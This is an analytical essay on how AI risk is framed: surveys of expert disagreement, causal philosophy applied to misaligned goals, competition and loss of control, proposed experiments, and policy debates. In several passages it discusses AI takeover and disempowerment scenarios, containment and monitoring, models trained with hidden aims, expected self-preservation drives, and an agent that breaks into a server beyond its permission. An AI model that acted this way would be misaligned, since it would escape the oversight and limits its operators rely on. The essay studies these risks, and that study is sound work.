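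This is useful evidence about which messages attract attention, but it has several weaknesses as evidence about action. Respondents said which messages they found compelling but didn't have to act on them. In the team's focus groups, people worried a great deal about jobs but rarely connected that worry with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The ranking is also relative, so even a persuasive message will come last if the other 17 are more persuasive. Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message can greatly lower a theme's score. A message about an AI therapist did this to the mental health theme, which otherwise scored about average.

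Trippenbach and colleagues write as advocates who believe the public needs to be mobilised against AI risks. They argue that concern about everyday harms will create demand for laws that also reduce larger ones. Their experiment doesn't test this claim, because it didn't ask respondents which laws they wanted. Someone moved by a message about jobs might prefer retraining or a tax on automation, and neither would do much to contain a dangerous system.

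Few experiments have measured support for specific AI policies under different framings. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, a 2025 study of how perceived risk and trust relate to support for light or strict regulation, says that research on how citizens evaluate AI policies remains scarce. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) compares Europeans who see AI mainly as a risk with those who see it mainly as an opportunity. Attitudes to regulation were more closely tied to politics in the first group and to whether people thought existing rules were adequate in the second. The study is correlational, so it can't show whether seeing AI as a risk changes which rules people want or whether something else, such as distrust of companies, explains both.

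*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer, with a survey that shows people pairs of proposed regulations and randomly varies three features: whether the purpose is to protect people from harm or to promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms write the rules, and whether the rules are national or international. People choose one regulation from each pair and say how strongly they support each. This design can measure how much people value each feature, but it varies the description of the remedy, not of the danger.

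No published experiment seems to have given people the goal-and-power, selection and loss-of-control framings and then asked them to choose between remedies. One would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could write four accounts of the Medicare breach: one about the agent's training, one about a company in a hurry, one about an open internet connection and one neutral. Readers could then divide a fixed budget between alignment research, regulation and monitoring, and decide whether to email a politician about the issue. To have a good chance of detecting a five-point difference in the share of readers who put one remedy first, researchers would need roughly 1,500 people per account. That size is manageable, since Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment alone had 4,800 participants.

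Such a study would also have to separate framing from information. If only one account mentions that employees' warnings went unheeded, its readers have learned something the others haven't. To test the effect of emphasis, researchers could give everyone the same facts and vary only which ones come first. They could also vary the explanation of what caused the breach, which would test the effect of the causal claims and most closely resemble the real disagreement.

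### What divides the experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience of machine learning and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a misbehaving system, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

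The table gives average agreement with five of Field's statements, from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
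| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

In this sample, safety researchers and academics disagree more about whether people could control AI systems than about what goals the systems will have. The two groups differ by more than one and a half points on whether people could switch AI systems off, but by only about a third of a point on whether the systems will want to preserve themselves.

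The outlooks do predict how fast people want AI to advance. Field asked when developers should build artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. People who wanted it soon rated the statement about switching AI off 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted it built rated it 1.8. Since slowing AI development is a remedy, this is the best evidence that experts' outlooks correlate with the remedies they prefer.

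Field didn't ask respondents to rank other interventions, so the results don't show which ones they would choose. Someone who doubts that people can switch off an advanced AI could conclude that alignment research is urgent because control will fail, or could equally want governments to build a better off switch, as MIRI does.

The sample is also small. About one in ten of the people Field emailed responded, and only 9 percent of those, about ten people at most, were safety researchers. Most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

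Field found that people who knew little about AI safety research were less concerned. Among those unfamiliar with "scalable oversight" (the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors), 41 percent thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 15 percent of those who knew the term well. He suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, which would produce the same pattern.

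Field's own experiment gives his explanation little support. He randomly assigned participants one of four short texts, ranging from a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell to a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. People's views barely changed, whichever text they read. However, a few pages can't teach people as much as a research literature would. With 87 people left at this stage, or about 22 per text, the survey could also have missed a moderate effect.

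In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined experts' arguments to find out what divides them. They used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026 into premises, which they sorted into current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values. Then they paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for the premises on which each pair conflicted.

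On existential risk, 40 percent of the underlying conflicts concerned causes, 26 percent forecasts, 19 percent current facts, and 11 percent values. Causes and forecasts made up smaller shares of the premises (29 and 11 percent), while current facts made up a larger share (39 percent). For example, Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligent AI is impossible, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

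Koçak and colleagues summarise the debate as one between design and emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as something its makers can anticipate and control, while pessimists see a process that develops beyond what people can foresee. This closely resembles Field's tool and agent outlooks. One study used a questionnaire and the other used recorded conversations, so their agreement is some reason to trust both.

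Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and their public arguments may not be their real reasons. Most of the arguments left at least one premise unstated, which the language models had to supply. Two people who checked 200 of the reconstructed arguments had no reservations about 196 of them. An earlier project, in which experts with opposing views spent months working through their disagreement, also traced it mainly to causes and forecasts.

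Koçak and colleagues compare optimists with pessimists, which leaves out much of the disagreement over remedies. Two common pessimistic arguments were that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for people and that technology would outpace human oversight. They count people who make either argument as pessimists, but those who make the first might fund alignment research, while those who make the second might fund monitoring. Nobody has published a comparable analysis of where these two groups disagree.

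Expert ratings of individual risks could help funders set priorities. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* plots experts' judgements of how severe and how likely 24 AI risks are, both in a baseline scenario and in one with measures to reduce them. The gap between the scenarios roughly indicates how much experts think each risk can be reduced, which matters more to a funder than how alarming the risk sounds. To compare alignment research with regulation, though, a funder would need separate estimates of each measure's effect and cost.

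### Whether people choose the framing that suits their work

People may favor the framing of AI risk that makes their own work look valuable. An interpretability researcher might emphasize hidden goals, for example, and a competition lawyer the race between companies. Field's figures partly fit this suspicion, since safety researchers are the most worried about catastrophe and people in industry are the most inclined to see AI as a tool.

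Yet the industry respondents disagreed most strongly that safety work wastes time. They were also slightly more doubtful than academics that people can always switch AI off. These answers don't fit a simple story of self-interest, in which those who build AI products would be the first to complain about safety work. But there were fewer than twenty industry respondents, so the differences may not mean much.

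People also choose their work because of what they believe. Trippenbach and colleagues, who count themselves among those concerned about AI's existential risks, say that early warnings of mortal danger moved all of them to act, so in their case the framing came first. A one-time survey can't show whether people took a job because of their beliefs or adopted their colleagues' view of the danger after taking it. To find out, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after they entered the field, preferably along with applicants who narrowly missed being hired.

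A little evidence comes from organisations that kept their framing of AI risk but changed their remedy when they changed their minds about what was achievable. MIRI spent two decades on technical alignment research, then moved to campaigning for a halt while still holding that the danger comes from AI systems' goals. In December 2026, a year after a similar turn at Google DeepMind, Anthropic's interpretability team stopped treating a complete account of a model as its main focus. The team was still worried about misalignment, but such an account had proved difficult, and it continues some basic research. Neither organisation switched to a framing that made its own expertise less relevant, which would have been a harder test.

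## Whether one framing can be truer than another

People may hold a framing because it suits their work and still be right. A competition lawyer who blames the race between AI companies might have adopted that view for poor reasons and yet have identified the main danger. Why someone believes a framing is a separate question from whether it is true, and there is a simple argument for caring mainly about truth:

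- Framings of AI risk make claims about causes.
- Claims about causes are true or false.
- People should therefore hold the framing whose claims are true.

### Which parts of a framing can be true

The goal-and-power and selection framings each name a cause, and either could be wrong about it. The loss-of-control framing only defines an outcome, so it can be unclear or useless but not false. People who use it to argue for containment add the causal claim that barriers and monitoring reduce the risk whatever makes a system misbehave. That claim would be false if some systems learned to defeat the barriers.

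Framings also serve as advice about where to look, and such advice isn't true or false either. It can still be bad, for example if people who follow it spend most of the money on a minor cause.

A causal claim has to be fairly specific before it can be true or false. "Competition makes AI dangerous" leaves out how much competition, compared with what, and which harm. Adding a second developer might matter much more than adding a tenth. "Bad goals make AI dangerous" has the further problem that people mean different things by "goal." A claim about what would happen if a system's goals changed isn't definite until the person making it can describe what it would take to change them.

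Even when the claims are complete, the argument assumes that only one framing makes true ones.

### An owl's hunger and its ancestry

An owl hunts a mouse because it is hungry. It also hunts because, over many generations, owls that hunted well left more offspring. Biologists call the first explanation proximate and the second ultimate. The two are compatible because natural selection produced the hunger that leads the owl to hunt.

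The goal-and-power and selection framings could both be true of the same AI system. Suppose developers keep the models that complete the most tasks, and these models have come to pursue results whether or not they have permission. One of them breaks into a server. Its goal explains the break-in, and the developers' selection of models explains why it has that goal.

The two explanations suggest remedies that work at different speeds. Feeding the owl might save the mouse tonight, while changing what evolution rewards would affect only later generations of owls. Similarly, retraining a model could change what it does next week, while a law that makes recklessness unprofitable mainly affects which models developers build next.

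Some claims do conflict, though. People who argue about gradual disempowerment disagree about whether most of the danger would vanish if developers could give AI systems the goals they intended. A person can accept that competition shapes AI systems' goals and still deny that competition would be dangerous if those goals were good.

### Collingwood's car accident

Another objection is that an event has many causes, and which one people call "the" cause depends on what they can change. The British philosopher R. G. Collingwood developed this idea in his 1938 paper *On the So-Called Idea of Causation*. In his example, a car skids on a corner, hits the kerb and overturns. The driver, the county's road surveyor and the manufacturer each name as the cause something they could have done differently. For the driver, it was taking the corner too fast; for the surveyor, a fault in the surface or slope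 of the road; and for the manufacturer, a design that put the car's centre of gravity too high.

People who blame the Medicare breach on the training, the company or the open connection may differ for the same reason.

Kronfeldner (2014), in *How norms make causes*, argues that what people are willing to change matters more than what they are able to change. Her main example, drawn from the work of two historians, is cancer. For decades after the Second World War, people usually blamed industry, and governments limited radiation and chemical emissions. During the 1980s, scientists found more evidence that people differ in how well their cells repair damage. The hazards had also proved too numerous, and too closely tied to the comforts of modern life, to remove. Attention shifted to whether people ate enough fresh vegetables. The chemicals still caused cancer, but people had become less willing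 to do anything about them.

The race to build AI may be in a similar position. Someone who takes it as given will look for the cause of an accident inside the model, while someone prepared to restrain it will count the race itself as a cause. Kronfeldner also describes a loop that could apply here. If everyone treats competition as normal, nobody tries to reduce it, so it stays normal.

However, Collingwood's point doesn't make causes a matter of opinion. In *Causal Laws and Causal Analysis* (1957), the philosopher William Dray distinguishes two tests that a historian applies before calling something the cause of an event: whether the event would have happened without it, and whether there is a reason to single it out from the other necessary conditions. Two historians might argue over whether Hitler's invasion of Poland or Britain's pledge to defend Poland caused the Second World War. Dray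 thinks they are mostly arguing about who was to blame, and could agree that both were necessary for the war. The driver, the surveyor and the manufacturer also single out different conditions, but whether the car would have stayed upright on a better road doesn't depend on which of them is asking.

Dray adds that a supposed cause becomes doubtful if something else would probably have produced the same result. This matters for any account that blames one reckless company. If a rival would have released a similar system a month later, the company's recklessness made little difference to the long-run danger, though the company may still deserve the blame.

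### What would change if one thing changed

The philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of causation makes this idea more exact. Popa (2016), in *Collingwood and Manipulability-based Approaches to Causation*, quotes his definition of a direct cause. Roughly, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while every other factor under consideration stays fixed. The size of the effect is a difference between two outcomes. If Y is the risk of disempowerment and B stands for the background circumstances, the effect of strong rather than weak competition is

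Y(competition set to strong, B) − Y(competition set to weak, B)

Something can be a cause even if nobody can carry out the intervention that would change it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* points out, the moon's gravity causes the tides although people can't adjust it. Competition could therefore be a major cause of AI risk even if no government can reduce it. In that case the selection framing would be true but offer little guidance on what to do.

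The background matters because causes can interact. The next table gives invented percentages for the risk of disempowerment in four imaginary worlds.

| AI systems' goals | Competition | Goals matter most | Competition matters most | Disaster needs both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended | Strong | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Unintended | Weak | 17 | 5 | 4 | 18 |
| Intended | Strong | 4 | 16 | 3 | 18 |
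| Intended | Weak | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In a world where goals matter most, correcting the goals lowers risk by 16 points and weakening competition lowers it by 3. In a world where competition matters most, correcting the goals lowers risk by 4 points and weakening competition lowers it by 15. In each world, one framing is clearly a better guide than the other.

In the world where disaster requires both causes, the total risk is 20 points. Correcting the goals removes 17 of them and weakening competition removes 16, so each camp can truthfully say that its remedy would remove most of the danger. Because these figures add up to 33, more than the total risk, the risk can't be divided into a share for each cause. In the world where either cause is enough, each remedy alone removes 2 points, but the two together remove 19. Each camp could then correctly say that the other's remedy is nearly useless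 by itself, but would be wrong to conclude that its own is better.

So there are facts about how much each change would achieve, but there isn't always a single best one. The useful question is which of these worlds is most like ours.

### Varying one factor at a time

To test whether competition is dangerous in itself, researchers would hold AI systems' goals fixed and vary the competition. They could put the same model into several simulated markets that differ only in how much a firm gains by acting before its rivals. If firms in the more competitive markets drop human approval sooner and their owners lose more influence, competition does harm that doesn't depend on the model's goals. If owners keep the same degree of control in every market, that is evidence against the idea that competition would disempower people even with aligned AI.

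This test deliberately leaves out any harm that competition does by giving AI systems worse goals. To include that harm, researchers would have to let developers retrain their models in each market and compare the results. Someone with the goal-and-power framing can expect competition to have a large effect when models are retrained and none when their goals are held constant. The two camps may disagree largely because one is thinking of competition's total effect and the other of the effect that remains once the goals are right.

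The reverse test holds competition fixed and varies the goals. Some firms in a market would get an ordinary model, and others would get an equally capable one that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden aim. If owners lost control about as often with either model, goals would matter less than the goal-and-power framing implies. That framing would gain support if owners lost control only at the firms with the altered model and weakening competition didn't help them.

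Containment is supposed to work regardless of why an agent tries to cross a barrier. Researchers could test this claim by keeping the barrier the same and varying the cause. One agent might have ambiguous instructions, another a malicious user, and a third a lasting goal on the other side of the barrier. If the barrier stopped the first two agents but not the third, whether containment works would depend on the cause.

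Real companies provide weaker evidence because several things usually change at once. The encyclopedia entry requires an intervention to affect the outcome only through the factor under study. Giving patients a drug fails this requirement if they recover because they expect to rather than because of the drug. A company that buys its main rival faces less competition, but it also has more money and staff to spend on safety. If its models then behave better, reduced competition may not be the reason. A law that applies only to companies above a certain size would be more informative, because researchers could compare companies just above the threshold with similar ones just below it.

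The closest experiments so far, by Paliskara and colleagues and by Srinivasan and colleagues, kept the model fixed and changed how the agents were organised. Neither team varied the competition between firms. Simulations are also limited by scale. As the encyclopedia entry notes in discussing earthquakes, a small model of a natural process can leave out forces that matter only at full size. Similarly, an experiment with agents incapable of taking over may miss what would matter most with agents that could.

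### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh offers a different pair of causal stories and claims that one of them can reconcile camps that usually oppose each other.

In the decisive story, a single superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe. One of Kasirzadeh's examples is a thought experiment attributed to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, in which an AI told to prove the Riemann hypothesis (a conjecture about prime numbers) takes over the Earth's resources to build the computers it needs.

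In the accumulative story, many AI systems each do limited damage. Kasirzadeh imagines the year 2040. Fake recordings have made it hard to believe anything, surveillance has weakened democracies, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments are too distrustful and overwhelmed to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

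Kasirzadeh recommends two sets of institutions, one for decisive risk and one for accumulative risk. The first would control advanced AI centrally, on the model of nuclear non-proliferation. The second would be a network of regulators who watch separate sectors and share data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole system.

One can test the accumulative story by holding the final shock fixed and varying the damage that came before it. If the same cyberattack would destroy a society weakened by that damage but not a healthy one, the earlier damage is a major cause of the collapse. But if losing power on three continents at once would ruin any society, the attack accounts for nearly all of the collapse, and the story becomes much more like the decisive one. Kasirzadeh's scenario is open to this objection because its trigger is so large, and a smaller one would have made a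 stronger case.

Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when it disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a crisis could spread across the world but not why people could never recover, and most economies did recover from the pandemic. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative story less plausible than the decisive one, and calls for simulations to investigate it. The lack of such a reason is a good case for doing the research, but it isn't evidence that the two are equally likely.

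The claim that the accumulative story reconciles opposed camps is partly right. Researchers who study bias, surveillance or misinformation have often worked apart from those who study extinction, and the story gives both a reason to study how today's harms combine. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) had already made the related argument that existing AI systems can raise the probability of catastrophes from other sources. For example, rivalry over AI could make a war between major powers more likely, and such a war could lead to the use of nuclear weapons.

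But people in the two camps can agree that both routes exist while disagreeing about how much risk comes from each. Someone who expects superintelligence within five years can accept everything Kasirzadeh writes about surveillance and still give all their money to preventing a sudden takeover.

### AI as normal technology, checked against late 2026

Another pair of rival pictures differs most over how soon to expect superintelligence, if ever. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out one of them in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually. They expect the largest effects to take decades, because new methods have to become useful products and organisations then have to learn to use them.

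"AI as Normal Technology" presents its thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction about its future and a prescription for how to treat it. Only the description and the prediction can be true or false. The prescription is to favour helping society withstand and recover from harm, which the paper calls resilience, over restricting who can have powerful AI. The paper argues that drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology. Confining powerful AI to a few companies, for instance, would add to those companies' power. This argument depends on how much harm would follow from being wrong either way, as well as on the prediction.

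The opposing view is *AI 2027*, a scenario from the same month in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly become superintelligent. On the same side, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to Narayanan and Kapoor and disputes six of their theses. The disagreement is mostly about facts, because four of the theses are about what AI will be like: that it will spread slowly, that there are strict limits on how fast it can progress, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, and that people can manage the risks by controlling AI without aligning it. The other two are about whether to give low priority to speculative or distant risks.

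In November 2025, authors from both sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It includes forecasts that readers can begin to check.

Both sides thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would outscore the best humans on all the leading benchmarks of the time, perhaps even ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. Progress has been at least that fast. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes ARC Prize's finding that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one.

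Narayanan and Kapoor warned that such scores would be weak evidence of whether AI could do people's jobs. A gap remains between the scores and performance on real work, but it is closing quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent's work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2.

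Both sides also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. This forecast failed in mathematics and theoretical computer science more than two years before then. In October 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that multiply whole numbers in slightly fewer steps than most experts had believed possible (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026). One could reserve "science" for discoveries that require experiments, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect the physical world to slow AI down. The failure counts against both sides, though the *AI 2027* side had said it only barely agreed with the forecast.

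The prediction of slow economic change has held up better. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found no widespread loss of jobs, but did find that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. But twenty months is too short to test a prediction about decades.

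The best evidence for choosing between the two framings is how much AI speeds up AI research. The joint statement predicts that automating parts of the work will help only moderately, because progress will then depend on the parts that remain. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, which is more than most people would call moderate but well short of the explosion in *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, so both sides accept this test.

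### What agreement on policy shows

The joint statement grew out of a workshop in July 2025 at which some of the authors spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, failed to find any. They went on to agree on several policies:

- Developers and governments should invest in alignment research, but nobody should rely on alignment as the last line of defence.
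- AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or government decisions.
- Frontier developers should have to disclose their safety measures and undergo independent audits, and whistleblowers should have stronger protection.
- Governments should build the expertise to follow what the industry is doing, and watch for rapid AI progress that a company keeps secret.
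- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.

This agreement shows that some decisions can be made before the facts are known. An audit is worth having if AI is a normal technology, because ordinary products also have dangerous faults, and it is worth more if AI is about to become superintelligent. The burden of an audit is also small compared with the harm from a mistake in either direction.

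The agreement between the two sides doesn't show that the facts are unimportant, because the authors selected policies that both sides could accept. They left out measures that the two sides disagree about because their forecasts differ, such as restricting who can have powerful AI. CFG's *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe* uses a similar filter, choosing twenty options that each do well in all five of its scenarios. This kind of filter protects against planning for only one future, but it also removes any measure that would be vital in one scenario and wasteful in the others, as a halt to frontier AI might be.

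The two sides also support some of the shared policies to different degrees. Both want alignment research, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it helpful and expect other controls to provide much of the protection, while *AI 2027* predicts that those controls will fail as AI systems surpass people. Both sides could endorse the same statement supporting alignment research and still disagree about whether it should get a tenth of a budget or most of it.

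Agreement between two camps does not make a policy right, either. Kulveit and colleagues would have reason to object to the last item on the list, because in their account AI disempowers people by spreading through the economy. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for agreement on what a good outcome requires instead of on particular policies. They name two requirements, which they call interdependent: a way for people to live alongside AI while keeping meaningful influence, and enough stability between rival powers to make that possible. If they are right, our world may resemble the one in which either problem is enough for disaster, and a policy that dealt with only one would achieve little.

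The agreement may also be temporary. Both sides accept that AI will be a fairly normal technology until it can do virtually everything people can, and that it would not be normal if it reached that point within the next decade. In November 2025, the three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for such systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them much later, if at all, and say their view will have failed if someone builds and deploys one within the decade. A list of shared policies becomes less useful as that point seems closer, and it matters more which side is right.

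## Choosing a framing to persuade or to build alliances

Someone who knew which framing of AI risk was right might still use another. A campaigner who fears that AI systems will seize power may talk to parents about chatbots and children, because parents will listen to that. An official with the same fear may call the risk a security problem, because the government funds security. The campaigner is trying to persuade an audience to accept a belief or support a policy. The official is choosing words strategically, to gain allies, money or rules, and may not need to change anyone's mind.

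### Describing AI as faulty software

*Reframing the AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes changing the words people use for the danger. It argues that talk of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, sounds like science fiction to the public and like past failed predictions to technical researchers, so anyone who takes the risk seriously in public loses standing. It says a better framing must be true and survive scrutiny, people must gain respect by acting on it, and their actions must reduce the risk.

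The post suggests describing AI systems as mechanisms without a will, specifically as software. Large programs are often so tangled that nobody fully understands them, and they contain bugs and security holes. Most people would agree that an unaudited program shouldn't be in charge of critical infrastructure. This argument supports interpretability research and keeping poorly understood models away from anything important, without making any claim about what a machine wants.

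The case is strongest for researchers who are already convinced. According to the post, a fair number of them keep quiet because the consequences of speaking up would be too serious. If they had a respectable way to support safety work, each one who used it would make it easier for the next. This is closer to strategy than to persuasion, and it would explain why wording could matter among researchers even though Hou and colleagues found that it had little effect on ordinary readers' views. Their experiment measured opinions, which may differ from what people would dare to say at work.

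But the software framing does not clearly meet the post's own requirements. The post cites Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, in which two framings describe the same outcomes, whereas "a program with bugs" and "an agent with goals" make different claims about AI. One commenter called comparing AI to software dangerously misleading, because it implies that developers know what they want AI to do and need only program it more carefully. In fact, they train models by a process they do not fully understand.

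The post also admits that the framing doesn't address AI companies' in-house experiments, which it considers the real issue. Audits of commercial products would not have covered the model behind the Medicare breach, because OpenAI did not intend to release it. The author suggests extending the framing to such cases with language borrowed from nuclear power and pollution, such as "glitches" that might "spill over" into the world. Once people had accepted the software argument, advocates could introduce examples of AI systems that act like agents.

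Advice about what sounds respectable also goes out of date quickly. Another commenter expected the stigma around AGI to fade as AI systems became more impressive. In September 2026, after Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the White House announced that Xi and President Trump had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

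### Amodei's advice on tone

Another reason to choose words carefully is to avoid a backlash. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) warned against thinking about AI risks in a "quasi-religious way". It seemed to him that when public worry peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible people got the most attention. They used language that resembled religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable. By 2025 and 2026, the opportunities of AI were driving many political decisions, even though the danger was closer. He recommends a sober, factual style that can survive changes in the political mood.

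The advice is sensible, and it fits the message tests in which existential risk came last. But the history is one man's impression, and politicians may have lost interest in the risks for other reasons, such as investment in AI or rivalry with China. Some writers give the opposite advice for general audiences. A commenter on *Reframing the AI Risk* cites the journalist Matthew Yglesias, who argued that comparisons with the *Terminator* films make the danger more concrete.

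Advice about tone is easy to confuse with advice about policy. Avoiding religious language doesn't help anyone judge which measures are excessive, because people can ask for drastic ones in dry prose, as Barnett and Scher did when they proposed a worldwide halt. In January Amodei wanted limited rules while the evidence accumulated, and he said stronger evidence of imminent danger could justify much more. By September he was calling, in the same sober tone, for companies to slow down.

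### When the audience backs a different remedy

A message can persuade an audience without producing the policy the speaker wanted. For example, a government could respond to fears about jobs by passing new labour laws and still leave experimental agents with open connections to the internet.

How much this matters depends on how many of the people who become worried go on to support the remedy. Suppose that, out of 100 people, a message about jobs convinces 30 that AI is a serious problem and a message about losing control convinces 10. If 60 percent of the second group then support containment rules, that message produces 6 supporters. The message about jobs does better only if more than 20 percent of the people it convinces also support containment rules. These numbers are invented because Trippenbach and colleagues didn't ask about support for particular laws.

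Appealing to another group's worry works best when the same remedy helps with both that worry and the advocate's own, as independent audits can. Monitoring training runs does much less for an accountant who fears losing their job. Support won this way may also not last, since the accountant may lose interest in AI policy after finding a new job.

Campaigners could check for this problem before spending much money, by asking people who liked a message to choose between several laws.

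### The uses of a vague word

People can sometimes form an alliance without sharing the same worry. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) describes safety as a "boundary object", an idea loose enough that different groups can work together without agreeing on its definition. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated discrimination as a safety problem, while California's SB 1047, a bill on advanced AI models, was mainly about mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could meet either document's standard for safety and fail the other's. Yet a White House executive order on AI addressed civil rights, disruption to jobs and biosecurity together, so people who disagreed about why AI is dangerous could all find something in it to support.

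Wang also points out that calling a policy "safety" can make its trade-offs easy to overlook. American limits on the export of advanced chips are mostly about competition with China, but they count as a safety measure too because they restrict who can build the most capable AI. By worsening relations between the two countries, the limits might increase the risk of catastrophe as much as they reduce it.

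Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in early 2025. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* reports that Britain and the United States had just declined to sign a declaration in favour of "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI at a summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said that policies for growth should take priority over safety regulation. It also reports that the American institute, which still had "safety" in its name, faced possible staff cuts. The new British name has political appeal, since few politicians oppose security. If it protected the British institute's budget and staff, the change was a small concession in return.

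Whether the name change did much harm depends on what work the institute stopped doing. The experts Axios consulted agreed that AI security includes protecting models from outside threats such as hacking. They defined safety more loosely, and some counted biased decisions as a safety problem, which a narrow security agenda might drop. Some safety work, such as stopping AI from generating child sexual abuse material, appeared to be continuing. Chris Sestito, who runs an AI security company, doubted that new names would change much, because he thought earlier efforts had been largely ineffective.

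The new name also leaves it unclear whether the institute's work covers loss of control. "Security" could mean only protection from hostile people, which would let the institute ignore a model that breaks into a server on its own, or it could include protection from the model itself, which would let the institute study loss of control under a heading that ministers like. A list of the institute's projects before and after the change would be much better evidence of its priorities than the name.

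### What "human control" commits anyone to

The United States and China have even less reason than two government departments to agree on what they fear, but both see some appeal in the idea of human control. Xi used the phrase in Washington in September while Trump resisted curbs on AI, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). He used it again when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, saying that the two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). This official Chinese account presents the line as Xi's view and quotes Trump only on other subjects. Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

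The next day, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent described something narrower but firmer: an agreement between the two leaders that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Vague wording helps here because China can support human control without admitting American inspectors, and the United States can support it without accepting the regulation Trump dislikes. Once both leaders have endorsed a phrase, their officials have a reason to meet and work out what it means. The September summit produced no major breakthroughs either, but the two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, and analysts told CBS News that its working groups could help prevent disputes from escalating.

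As a commitment, though, the phrase is weak. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes Bessent at more length. People should be "involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". SI stands for superintelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI. Several of these words leave a great deal open:

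- "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, that an officer can veto one, or only that a commander authorised the whole operation the day before.
- "Major" could exclude an attack by a single drone.
- "SI" could cover software that already picks out targets, or only systems that nobody has built yet.

Even under the strictest reading, the agreement might not keep humans in control. An officer who had to approve 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each, even without sleeping. Each country would also struggle to check whether a person in the other's command centre had approved a strike. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported nine days after the talks that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

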